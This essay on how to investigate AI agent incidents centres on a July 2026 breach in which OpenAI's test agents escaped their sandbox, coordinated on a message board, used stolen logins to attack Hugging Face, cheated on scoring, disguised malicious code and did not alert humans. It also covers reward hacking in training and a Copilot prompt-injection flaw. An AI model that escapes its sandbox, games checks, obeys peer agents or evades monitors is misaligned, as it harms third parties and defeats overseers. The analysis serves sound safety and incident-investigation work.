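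There is some evidence that this type of incident was already known. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that METR had reported a few months before the breach that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. An OpenAI employee quoted in TIME magazine said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company (CNAS, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though only the cases before July bear on what it could have foreseen.

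In May, agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins to create a repository there and run a program that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack and does not say whether anyone noticed it at the time.

The strength of the reply depends on how specifically one describes the hazard. "An agent might do something harmful" covers every possible incident, so it doesn't help anyone choose a precaution. "Agents taking a hacking test will try to reach the internet through any server that is connected to it" is specific enough to act on. By July 7, OpenAI had strong evidence for the second statement, and cutting the server's connection would have closed that route whatever flaw the agents found next. OpenAI had much less evidence on May 8, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task first attacked the server. Knowing that agents cheat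 on tests gives only limited reason to expect that one will break into the company's own systems.

### What engineers should change in the model

Foreseeability helps decide who should have acted, but it doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did or how to train the next model differently. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay that rejects the rogue-AI story, still notes that one of the two models under test powered nearly all the agents involved. This suggests the model made a difference, although the share also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

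Choosing the model was a human decision too, but so is choosing any part of any machine, and an engineer can't learn from that what was wrong with the part.

OpenAI found a more useful answer by reviewing what its models had done in training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine. It then changed the time directly and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI was teaching the model to break into things without anyone having decided to, so a timeline of managers' decisions would not have revealed it.

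In the Moerdijk investigation, Shell's failure to repeat its tests stands out only to someone who knows that the new catalyst reacted with the liquid. Studying a model can similarly lead investigators to a human decision they would otherwise have missed.

Anthropic studied its Claude models after cybersecurity incidents. It found no single root cause, but found that biased reasoning had decreased from one model to the next, and it suspects that changes to the training tasks were responsible. It also added a pre-release test, a hacking exercise misconfigured so that it has no permitted solution. Many agents in ExploitGym faced a similar situation. Investigators who looked only at who approved what might never have thought of this test.

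The commentator Rod Trent insists that an agent is not a coworker, but also compares it to an unpredictable intern with access to live systems. The newsletter Platformer explains that both descriptions are tempting because AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them.

METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and to analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nguyen and her co-authors would rather start with management. But investigators normally examine the equipment after an accident, so anyone who regards an agent as equipment has good reason to support METR's request.

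## The agent as a condition of the system

An investigation may find no broken equipment. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents needed only the permissions for installing software to write messages in folder names. As far as the researchers know, nobody designed the package server to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had trained the model to persist with hard tasks and, in other settings, to work with other agents. Many safety researchers would look for the cause in how the permissions, the server and the training interacted. They treat an agent as one component in a system of people, rules and machines, and study what allowed its behaviour to do harm.

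The agents' tasks are good evidence for this approach. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. The two effects overlap, since an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working, but both suggest that the same model would have done much less harm with solvable tasks and a smaller reasoning budget.

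### How a CAST investigation works

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) pairs it with an investigation method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). In STAMP, controllers work at several levels, and each has to keep the level below within safe limits. A regulator does this for a company, a manager for a team, and an engineer for a program.

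*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) treats security as a control problem too, so one analysis can cover both the security failures in the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the models' behaviour.

Take the furniture company, whose agent deleted the live customer database instead of the old test copy. A CAST investigation would run roughly as follows:

1. State the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it. The hazard is losing customer records that nobody can restore. The limit is that nobody deletes live data without a working backup.
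2. Draw the control structure as it worked on the day. The operator instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and a manager is responsible for the backup. Instructions run downwards and feedback runs upwards.
3. Find each unsafe control action. A controller may give a harmful instruction, fail to give a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon. The agent deleted the live database, and the manager never ordered a repair of the backup.
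4. Ask why each action made sense to the controller, given its picture of the process. The agent had two names that differed by one letter, and nothing marked either database as live. The manager had heard of no problem with the backup.
5. Look for flaws in the feedback. The backup program had sent warnings for six weeks, to the mailbox of someone who had left.

Asking why an action made sense keeps investigators from stopping at "the agent chose the wrong database". In *Engineering a Safer World*, investigators start with the physical process and work up through the higher levels. They then study how the controllers communicated and how the organization drifted towards danger before writing recommendations.

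The method can be applied to systems that do not centre on a machine. In a 2025 master's thesis at MIT, Braden Brower applied it to the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington to study conditions that raise sailors' risk of suicide and substance abuse.

### Three controllers in the July 2026 breach

The hazard in the breach was that an agent's commands could affect machines outside its test. Each agent was meant to affect only its own sandbox and the software OpenAI had given it to attack. The table covers three of the controllers that were supposed to stay within that limit or enforce it.

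| Controller | Unsafe control action | What the controller could see | What the controller apparently could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with an unsolvable task, July 8–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Its instructions, a published paper about the test, and other agents' messages | How OpenAI scored the test |
| The on-call responder, June 27 | Advised that the test could continue | Agents probing the network and using the package server as a message board and a way in | That agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before |
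| The leader who approved the restart, July 7 | Let the test resume | An outage, signs of a break-in, and a list of repairs | The message board, and the help agents had given one another |

The agents' picture of the process was partly accurate. Many concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible. But they also inferred from the paper that describes ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, and they could have received full marks by submitting them. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that check worked. They got no feedback that could correct their mistake, because an agent's run ended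 when it submitted an answer.

This false belief explains why the agents kept going, but not why they were willing to break into another company, which one of them described in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". They may have been willing partly because of who was giving them instructions. OpenAI had intended the agents to take their tasks from the test alone, but in a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work originating with a single coordinating agent. The agent that ran code on Hugging Face's system after reading "GO" had also received a six-minute deadline from the sender. It reasoned that "authorization" had arrived, and so accepted an order from a sender that had no authority to give one.

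The on-call responder knew about the message board but seems not to have known that agents had created two administrator accounts on the server the previous evening. According to OpenAI's account, responders did not find an unauthorized user until July 5. A responder could have thought this was a noisy hacking test inside a closed network, and it makes sense to let such a test run. But agents were already using the server to reach other machines, which was evidence that the network was not closed enough.

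A CAST investigator would next ask what rule the responder was applying and whether anyone on call had authority to stop a research run. OpenAI later promised to define which behaviours require escalation and who decides on a pause, which suggests that neither was clear.

OpenAI has not named whoever approved the restart, and it is unclear whether they were among the leaders who did not know about the message board. Shortly before 13:00 on July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which would have somewhat reassured anyone who checked it that day. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. The repairs had blocked the method agents used to gain administrator control, but since May agents had also been reaching the internet by making the server send requests for them, and they soon found a new way to do that.

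Other parts of the company had information that would have changed this picture. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, suggests why no one combined it. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd behaviour by a model, a security system could detect suspicious use of a login, and whoever ran the server could see a malfunction. Each observation was partial and implied a different response. More reviewers would not have helped unless someone combined their findings.

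A full investigation would continue up the organization. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether its safeguards are adequate, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. An investigator would ask what each group had heard about the events of May and June, and what it would have needed to hear to intervene.

### How a warning becomes normal

Organizations can also get used to danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time, engineers and managers judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People's idea of what is normal shifts a little with each decision, so it can happen without anyone knowingly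 ignoring a danger.

Singh applies the idea to the July 7 restart. Because restarting a repaired service can look like a return to normal, people may treat the repair as reason enough to continue, without working out what the earlier failures mean for the test as a whole. Singh would require OpenAI's safety team to assess findings from both research and security staff before any restart, give the team power to refuse it, and have the company record its reasons.

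Vaughan's idea fits June 27 better than July 7. In June, responders knew that agents were misusing the server and decided the test could go on. In July, the leaders did not know the message board existed, so they could not have grown used to it. People at NASA also saw the damage return over several years, whereas OpenAI's two decisions were ten days apart and may have involved different people. But Singh's remedy, a review of everyone's findings, is sensible either way because it helps both people who lack information and people who have it but have stopped worrying about it.

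### Acting correctly in the wrong world

The agents' mistake about the scorer resembles an old problem in automation. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) revisits the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the real one. It takes an action that suits the situation it has modelled, but the real situation is different.

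The main example is MCAS, a program that Boeing added to the 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down if it rose too steeply. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, the aircraft was flying normally, but a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS responded as designed by pushing it down.

Dekker and Woods call automation of this kind strong, silent and difficult to direct. MCAS was strong because it adjusted the tail faster than the pilots could counter with their switches, and it could start again five seconds after stopping. It was silent because the manuals didn't name it, and the first crew didn't know it existed. The second crew found it difficult to direct. They could stop it by cutting power to the motor that adjusted the tail, but at the speed they were flying they couldn't move the tail by hand, and when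 they restored the power, MCAS started again.

Many people claimed afterwards that the automation had not failed. Dekker and Woods think these people defined the system too narrowly. The single sensor, the missing warnings and the pilots' means of taking over belonged to the system as much as the software did.

Much of this description fits OpenAI's test. The agents were strong, with days of computing time and a server that could reach the internet. They wrote their plans in their reasoning and on the board, but were silent in practice because OpenAI had no monitor reading either. They were also difficult to direct, and OpenAI is now developing tools to let responders find and stop every run of a particular test or type of agent. "Literal-minded" fits less well, because MCAS had no way to check its sensor, whereas the agents knew they were unsure about the scorer and went to great lengths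 to find out more.

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) extends the argument to AI agents and presents findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One automated system could hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft was harder for the crew to recover. Systems meant to limit failures could themselves fail, and false alerts could lead crews to act wrongly. Eighteen cases cannot show how often this happens, but they are relevant to OpenAI's remedies. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe incidents, and an automatic shutdown is another controller that needs accurate feedback.

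Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects similar trouble in ordinary software operations. He is responding to Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should respond first when a service fails and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein regards such an agent as control automation because it monitors the service and corrects it. He cites Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more states of a system. AI agents are complex enough to handle a great many states, so Tane's idea could work, but this complexity also makes their behavior hard for people to predict.

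Suppose the furniture company puts an agent on call, and one night the order system slows down. The agent restarts the database, and thousands of waiting orders arrive at once and slow the system further. The agent restarts the database again, then switches to an old backup. By the time it calls an engineer, three attempted repairs have obscured the original fault, and the agent may still be making changes. Hochstein worries most about incidents of this kind, in which people have to understand a problem that an agent has already made worse, and perhaps fight the agent for control.

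This is a prediction, but Hochstein thinks the July breach supports the premise that agents pursue goals in ways people would not expect. He points out that everyone would think a colleague unreasonable for using unknown security flaws to get past the company's own defences.

### If everything is a condition, who answers for it?

An investigator who shows why every action made sense may seem to excuse everyone. A company might welcome the finding that "the system" failed, because nobody can discipline a system. Automation researchers have met a related difficulty. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* places automation failures within a wider system of several people and machines. Chiou's *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) discusses the limits of the concept of "automation failure" as the system's boundaries expand.

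The best reply is that a control structure gives each controller a duty to keep something within limits, so an investigator can address the finding about the restart to whoever had the authority to approve the restart. Someone also gave the agent its freedom to choose a course of action. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Samir Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, calls this freedom "delegated discretion". Singh argues that the companies that build and deploy agents remain responsible for maintaining the limits on it, even when they did not anticipate what an agent would do.

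Explaining an action does not always excuse it. The analysis of June 27 shows that responders already knew about the message board, which makes the advice to continue harder to defend.

The reply is less convincing where nobody clearly had the duty. If OpenAI's staff did not know who could stop a test, an investigator can fault whoever should have decided that. But that person is likely to be senior and far removed from the harm, and may have had hundreds of other decisions to make. CAST also gives investigators little help in ranking their findings, so a company could bury an awkward finding in a long list.

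### An agent that looks for the hole

An agent can search for a way round a barrier instead of relying on the holes in James Reason's Swiss cheese model to line up by chance. Suppose one attempt to escape from a sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. With 30,000 agents, it is about 95%. If the first agent to escape then posts its method on a message board, the others can use it.

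OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They were more capable than this calculation assumes because they learned from failed attempts and adopted one another's cheats. OpenAI now warns that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, and it wants several independent controls to back up each protection.

This objection is serious for the idea of passive holes, but less serious for STAMP. Engineers who treat security as a control problem expect someone to probe for weaknesses, and a CAST analysis treats the agent as a controller with a goal and a model of the process. Engineers can therefore remove the agent's reasons to look for a way out, as well as the ways out themselves.

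But a controller with a goal is more than a background condition, and agents in similar positions sometimes acted differently. According to OpenAI, one agent read on the board that others were running code on Hugging Face's servers, judged this "clearly unethical" and declined to join. The agent that received the "GO" message had similar doubts but went ahead. Their tasks and the messages they had read may have differed, but both had the same rules, servers and supervision, so those conditions alone cannot explain why only one refused.

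## The agent as an actor

To find out why one agent refused to attack Hugging Face while another went ahead, an investigator has to study how each agent understood its task, what it knew, and which options it considered. Some researchers think every investigation of an accident involving an AI agent should do this.

The best argument for treating the agent as an actor is that OpenAI's decisions explain only part of the breach. The agents, not any person, chose to look for the scoring method instead of submitting an answer, to look for it at Hugging Face, and to use other people's logins to get in. An investigator who leaves out those choices cannot say what the same model would do on a different server.

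People can ask why an agent did something without believing that it is conscious or guilty. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, recounts that Google accepted some responsibility and promised to make the software better at predicting what large vehicles will do. To choose that remedy, its engineers presumably had to work out what the car had predicted the bus would do, which did not require deciding whether the car had feelings or deserved punishment.

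### Four kinds of agency

Nyholm, a philosopher, classifies agents by what they can do, not by what they might experience. He describes four kinds of agency, from the simplest to the most advanced:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A robot has it if it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer does.
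- Supervised and deferential agency is doing so under an authority who can step in, such as a referee.
- Responsible agency includes the ability to understand criticism of one's actions, and to defend or change them in response.

An automated car finds its way to a destination and follows traffic rules, and either the person inside or the engineers who update it can overrule it. But it cannot discuss the reasons for its driving. Nyholm compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, while the parent watches. The child does most of the raking, but the parent set the goal and supervises, so Nyholm regards it as something they do together. He thinks people and automated cars collaborate in the same way, with the people responsible.

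OpenAI's agents fit this description less well. They could pursue goals in far more settings than a car can, and they reasoned about rules even when they broke them. But nobody was supervising the attack, and many of the agents deferred to one another. Nyholm limits his analysis to machines that people control, or can at least stop and update, and he accepts that machines beyond human control would need a different analysis. OpenAI's agents fell between these two cases, because the company could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing.

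The agents also came closer to responsible agency than a car does. Wijk and colleagues describe one that found it could send email from the Modal customer's program that agents had taken over. It considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security) and asked other agents on the message board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one dropped the idea. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected was the one that had found the Hugging Face logins, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

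### Three levels of cause

An investigator who knows that an agent can make choices still has to find where a choice went wrong. Aviation investigators sort the errors of pilots and crews with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann say they thought it necessary because human error had played a part in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, but most reporting systems had no theory of error behind them, so their data were hard to use in choosing remedies.

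*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) reports that HFACS began in the US military and builds on James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions. HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. Suppose a pilot lands too fast, which is the unsafe act. The pilot may have been tired (a precondition) because a supervisor had scheduled too many flights (unsafe supervision). The supervisor may have done this because the airline had cut its staff (an organizational influence).

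*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI, tracing an incident through system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). For example, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

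Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. They concern how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could get. For example, an instruction may be vague, an account may have more permissions than the job requires, or a web page may contain an attacker's hidden instructions.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. The agent may fail to notice something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose badly among the options (decision-making) or carry out its choice incorrectly (action execution). An agent also makes a cognitive error when it performs the wrong task well, as when a shopping agent skilfully manipulates a customer into buying an unsuitable product. Ezell and colleagues define these errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.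 They expect system and contextual factors to lie behind each error, so an investigator who finds an error should look for those factors too.

The furniture company could use the framework as follows. If the developer had trained the model mostly on tasks that rewarded finishing and rarely rewarded asking a question, that training would be a system factor. The contextual factors are the operator's failure to name the database, the two near-identical names, and the permission to delete either. The cognitive error depends on what the agent's log shows, as in these four possible versions.

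| Kind of error | What the log might show | What people might change |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent never checked when anyone had last used each database | Show the date of last use beside each name |
| Understanding | It saw an order from a minute earlier but took it for test data | Label live data clearly |
| Decision-making | It wrote that it was unsure which database was live, then picked one | Train the model to ask when it is unsure |
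| Action execution | It chose the test copy but entered the other name | Make the agent confirm the full name before a deletion |

Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would have prevented the accident in all four versions, and the company should do that first. The kind of error still matters because the company will give the agent other jobs. An agent that guesses when it is unsure may also guess which customer should get a refund, and an agent that handles refunds needs permission to issue them.

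Sorting errors this way can also reveal patterns across incidents. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when someone writes it in a simple code. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding and connect it with models that succeed at a task in English but fail in other languages.

The classification is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the attacker's commands for the user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Teaching it to recognize malicious text would help only in the first case.

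### Why the agents joined the attack

The evidence on the July 2026 breach is much better, because investigators could read the agents' chains of thought. These records show what an agent wrote before it acted, though they may not show its real reasons.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants, on the morning of July 11. Each agent could have several reasons. The model tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or logins. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely, but direct orders from other agents seem to explain less of why agents joined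 than their interest in the scorer does.

The agents generally did not think the attack was part of their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and found no agent that had concluded it was intended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

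The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, but they knew that Hugging Face was off limits. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, joining the attack was therefore an error of decision-making. Reminding an agent of a limit it already knows may still help, by affecting which considerations it acts on. Instructions in OpenAI's coding product that encourage agents to stay within bounds were part of the setup that greatly reduced such attacks in later experiments.

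More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. The 533 were those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

At least one agent declined completely after concluding that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the coordination "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded, "We should not." A different agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen logins.

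Wijk and his co-authors also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none tried to. One thought reporting exposed logins was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user", and didn't look for another way to reach someone. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were an authority. One of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

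The agents' reasoning rarely mentioned people, whether to inform them or to deceive them, although the agents often planned how to get past automated security checks. One of the clearer exceptions was an agent that labelled a malicious code change as a network diagnostic.

### Changing the model

These findings suggest remedies that investigators may miss if they examine only the tools or the control structure. OpenAI's repairs after the July 4 outage left the model unchanged, and the company's agents soon reached the internet again. Better barriers might have stopped them, but barriers protect only the networks that have them.

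OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists many changes to training. The company is adding material on unauthorized access and harm to third parties earlier in training, before reinforcement learning. It will also assess models it never plans to release, including those it uses to teach other models. This matters because the research model behind most of the attack was not meant for the public, and a model that learns from another may pick up its habits.

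OpenAI is also setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run. When it reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply. Staff who watched only the overall rate would have seen nothing unusual, so the thresholds depend on severity.

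Other changes address what the agents wrote during the attack. OpenAI is building training tasks in which an agent should keep to its original permissions even after it finds exposed logins or meets "persuasive peers". The agent that wrote "No user" shows why rewarding agents for reporting broken tasks may not be enough, since somebody also has to receive the reports.

The agents' reasoning also shows why a simple penalty might not work. A threat to fail cheaters would not deter an agent that already expects to fail. Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early because it believed that the scorer would fail it anyway and that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

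Retraining has its own risks. Ezell and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. OpenAI also did not foresee the combined effect of the changes in its GPT-4o update. A developer that retrains a model should therefore keep improving the barriers around it.

### Does this treat a program as a person?

Critics of human-like language can accept that an agent makes choices in Nyholm's sense and still object that words such as "knew" and "wanted" suggest the wrong explanation. For example, OpenAI writes that the agent that received the "GO" message "forgot its initial qualms", but the record shows only that the agent stopped mentioning them. It may have lost track of them or taken the message as permission that settled them.

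The difference affects the remedy. If the agent lost track of its limits, engineers could repeat them during long tasks. If it took the message as permission, they should teach it to check who is allowed to give permission. Its remark that authorization had arrived favours the second explanation. Investigators can avoid this kind of mistake by describing what an agent wrote and did before they label it with a word for human behaviour.

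Counting agents as if they were people can also mislead. Nearly all of the 700 agents that joined the attack ran on the same model, so their choices were more like one driver's habit observed on hundreds of trips than 700 people's separate decisions, although the agents also influenced one another through the board. An investigator should study the model to explain the general pattern and look at individual runs to explain the exceptions.

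### Does it let management off?

Nguyen and her co-authors fear that questions about a model's behaviour will distract from managers' decisions. The public record of the breach partly supports this concern. It includes a breakdown of why 100 agents joined the attack, but no explanation of why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. OpenAI and the outside investigators had agreed in advance that the investigation would not cover the company's safeguards or its own response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report has almost no verbatim reasoning from the models, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either".

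Ezell and colleagues' framework has a similar gap. HFACS has separate levels for supervision and for the organization, but the framework's three categories have no obvious place for either. At the furniture company, an investigator who followed the framework closely would record the model's training, the names and the permission, but might leave out the manager who let the backup stay broken for six weeks. Investigators should add the two missing levels, which is easy to do because the categories are not meant to be exhaustive.

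But people can explain a machine's conduct without excusing the company. Three months after Google's car hit the bus, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Both companies looked into what their cars had got wrong, and Tesla promised better sensors, much as Google had promised better software. Google accepted some of the responsibility, but Tesla accepted none and insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

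The questions that investigators use the agents' records to answer also apply to the people involved. Without naming its on-call staff, OpenAI could publish what they knew on June 27, what they thought their job was, and whether they considered stopping the test.

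## Which causes made the difference, and how to measure it

OpenAI's managers, the design of its test and the research model all helped to cause the July 2026 breach, but people who accept this can still disagree about which mattered most. When an accident involves AI agents, investigators can settle some of these disagreements by experiment, rather than having to argue from the record as they do when only humans are involved.

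Investigators usually test a cause counterfactually, by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. After an accident involving only people, they can only imagine the answer. The furniture company cannot have its engineer repeat that Friday's work with two clearly named databases, because the engineer now knows the outcome.

The company can do this with an agent by copying the two databases, giving the agent the same instruction and permissions, and running it 1,000 times with no memory of earlier runs. It can then rename one database and run the agent another 1,000 times. A replay is a rerun in which an agent faces the situation of an incident again, either unchanged or with one thing altered.

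One replay proves little, because a model's output is partly random. The same agent may delete the live database in one run and ask a question in the next. Investigators therefore measure a factor's effect over many replays, as the rate of harm with the factor minus the rate without it. If the agent deletes the live database in 200 of 1,000 runs with similar names and in 30 of 1,000 with clear names, the similar names add 17 percentage points to the risk.

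### Why shares of the cause don't add up

Suppose a company uses agent A for difficult tasks, some of which are impossible, and the agent has no way to report the impossible ones. The company could add a way to report them, switch to agent B, or do both. These invented figures show how often the agent would cause harm in each case.

| | No way to report | A way to report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 1% |
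| Agent B | 2% | 0.5% |

Adding a way to report removes 19 points of the 20-point risk, and switching to agent B removes 18. Both measurements are correct, but they can't be treated as shares of the cause, because the missing reporting channel would then account for 95% of the harm and the choice of agent for 90%, a total of 185%. The total exceeds 100% because most of the harm needed both agent A and the missing channel, so either change prevents it and both measurements count it.

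The effect of a change also depends on what the company has already done. Once there is a way to report, switching agents removes only another half point.

Someone who needs shares that add up to the total, perhaps to divide a bill, can average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could be made. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The two changes together remove 19.5 points of risk, of which the reporting channel's share is 10.25 and the switch of agent's share is 9.25. These shares divide credit but don't predict what any change would do. A company that adds only the reporting channel will reduce its risk by 19 points, not 10.25.

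So the question "was it the agent or the system?" may have no numerical answer, even with perfect data. An investigator can still say how much harm each change would prevent and how much work it would take. The reporting channel might take a day to build, while a new agent might need months of testing.

The answer also depends on what the agent is compared with. Agent A looks dangerous compared with agent B, but it would look like a safeguard compared with an agent that caused harm in 40% of runs. Anyone who blames the agent should therefore say who or what would otherwise have done the job. The need to specify this alternative is also the difficulty with the substitution test.

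### Changing the setting

OpenAI tested the same models in a bare setup and with the system prompt and scaffolding from its coding product. With the product's prompt and scaffolding, the models' attacks on outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so the bare setup made the difference in about 99% of the attacks. The model may still be responsible for more than the remaining 1%, since a better model might have behaved well in the bare setup too.

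OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so nobody can tell which helped. It also published the ratio without the rates. A hundredfold fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. A company that launched 10,000 agents could still expect about 50 attackers in the first case and one in the second. Even one may be too many if agents share what they find, as they did with the Hugging Face logins.

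OpenAI also tested a safeguard on the records of some of the July runs. It found that the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is weaker evidence than a rerun, because the records cover only what the agents did when nothing stopped them. An agent whose action had been blocked might have tried something else.

Investigators can test instructions separately from scaffolding. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried three prompts on 22 models in 23 hacking exercises. One prompt had no rule against cheating, one told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheaters would fail. The strictest prompt cut the rate of cheating to 8.5%, from 33.0% with no rule, a drop of 24.5 percentage points.

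That average hides large differences between models, and in four of them a stricter prompt increased cheating. Each of those results rests on only 23 runs per prompt, one for each exercise, so some of the increases may be due to chance. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. An investigator who counted only web searches would therefore have overestimated how much the prompt reduced cheating.

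The evidence on impossible tasks in the OpenAI breach is observational, not experimental. A task that no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up on the message board.

This is a strong correlation, but removing the unsolved tasks might not have removed most of the discussion. Unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways, and agents with merely hard tasks might have started their own message board. OpenAI could find out by running the same agents on the test without those tasks, or by giving the agents a way to report them. It has not published such an experiment.

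Its finding about reasoning time comes closer to showing cause, because OpenAI itself decided how long each agent could reason. Agents with more time used the board more. Unless OpenAI gave more time to particular tasks or models, the extra time probably caused at least part of the increase.

### Changing the agent

Gray Swan, a security startup, does the reverse and gives different models the same tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario that closely resembles the furniture company's accident. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

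Cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In these scenarios, replacing the worst model with the best would lower the rate by 62 percentage points without any change to the setting. The developer's general approach to safety doesn't explain the whole range, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

These figures are good evidence that an agent's conduct depends on more than its surroundings. They provide little evidence of how much the surroundings matter, because Gray Swan compared models rather than settings. An average can also hide differences between scenarios that matter to a deployer. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or every time in two of the 25. In the second case, it would be the wrong choice for a company whose work resembles those two scenarios.

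### Changing the other agents

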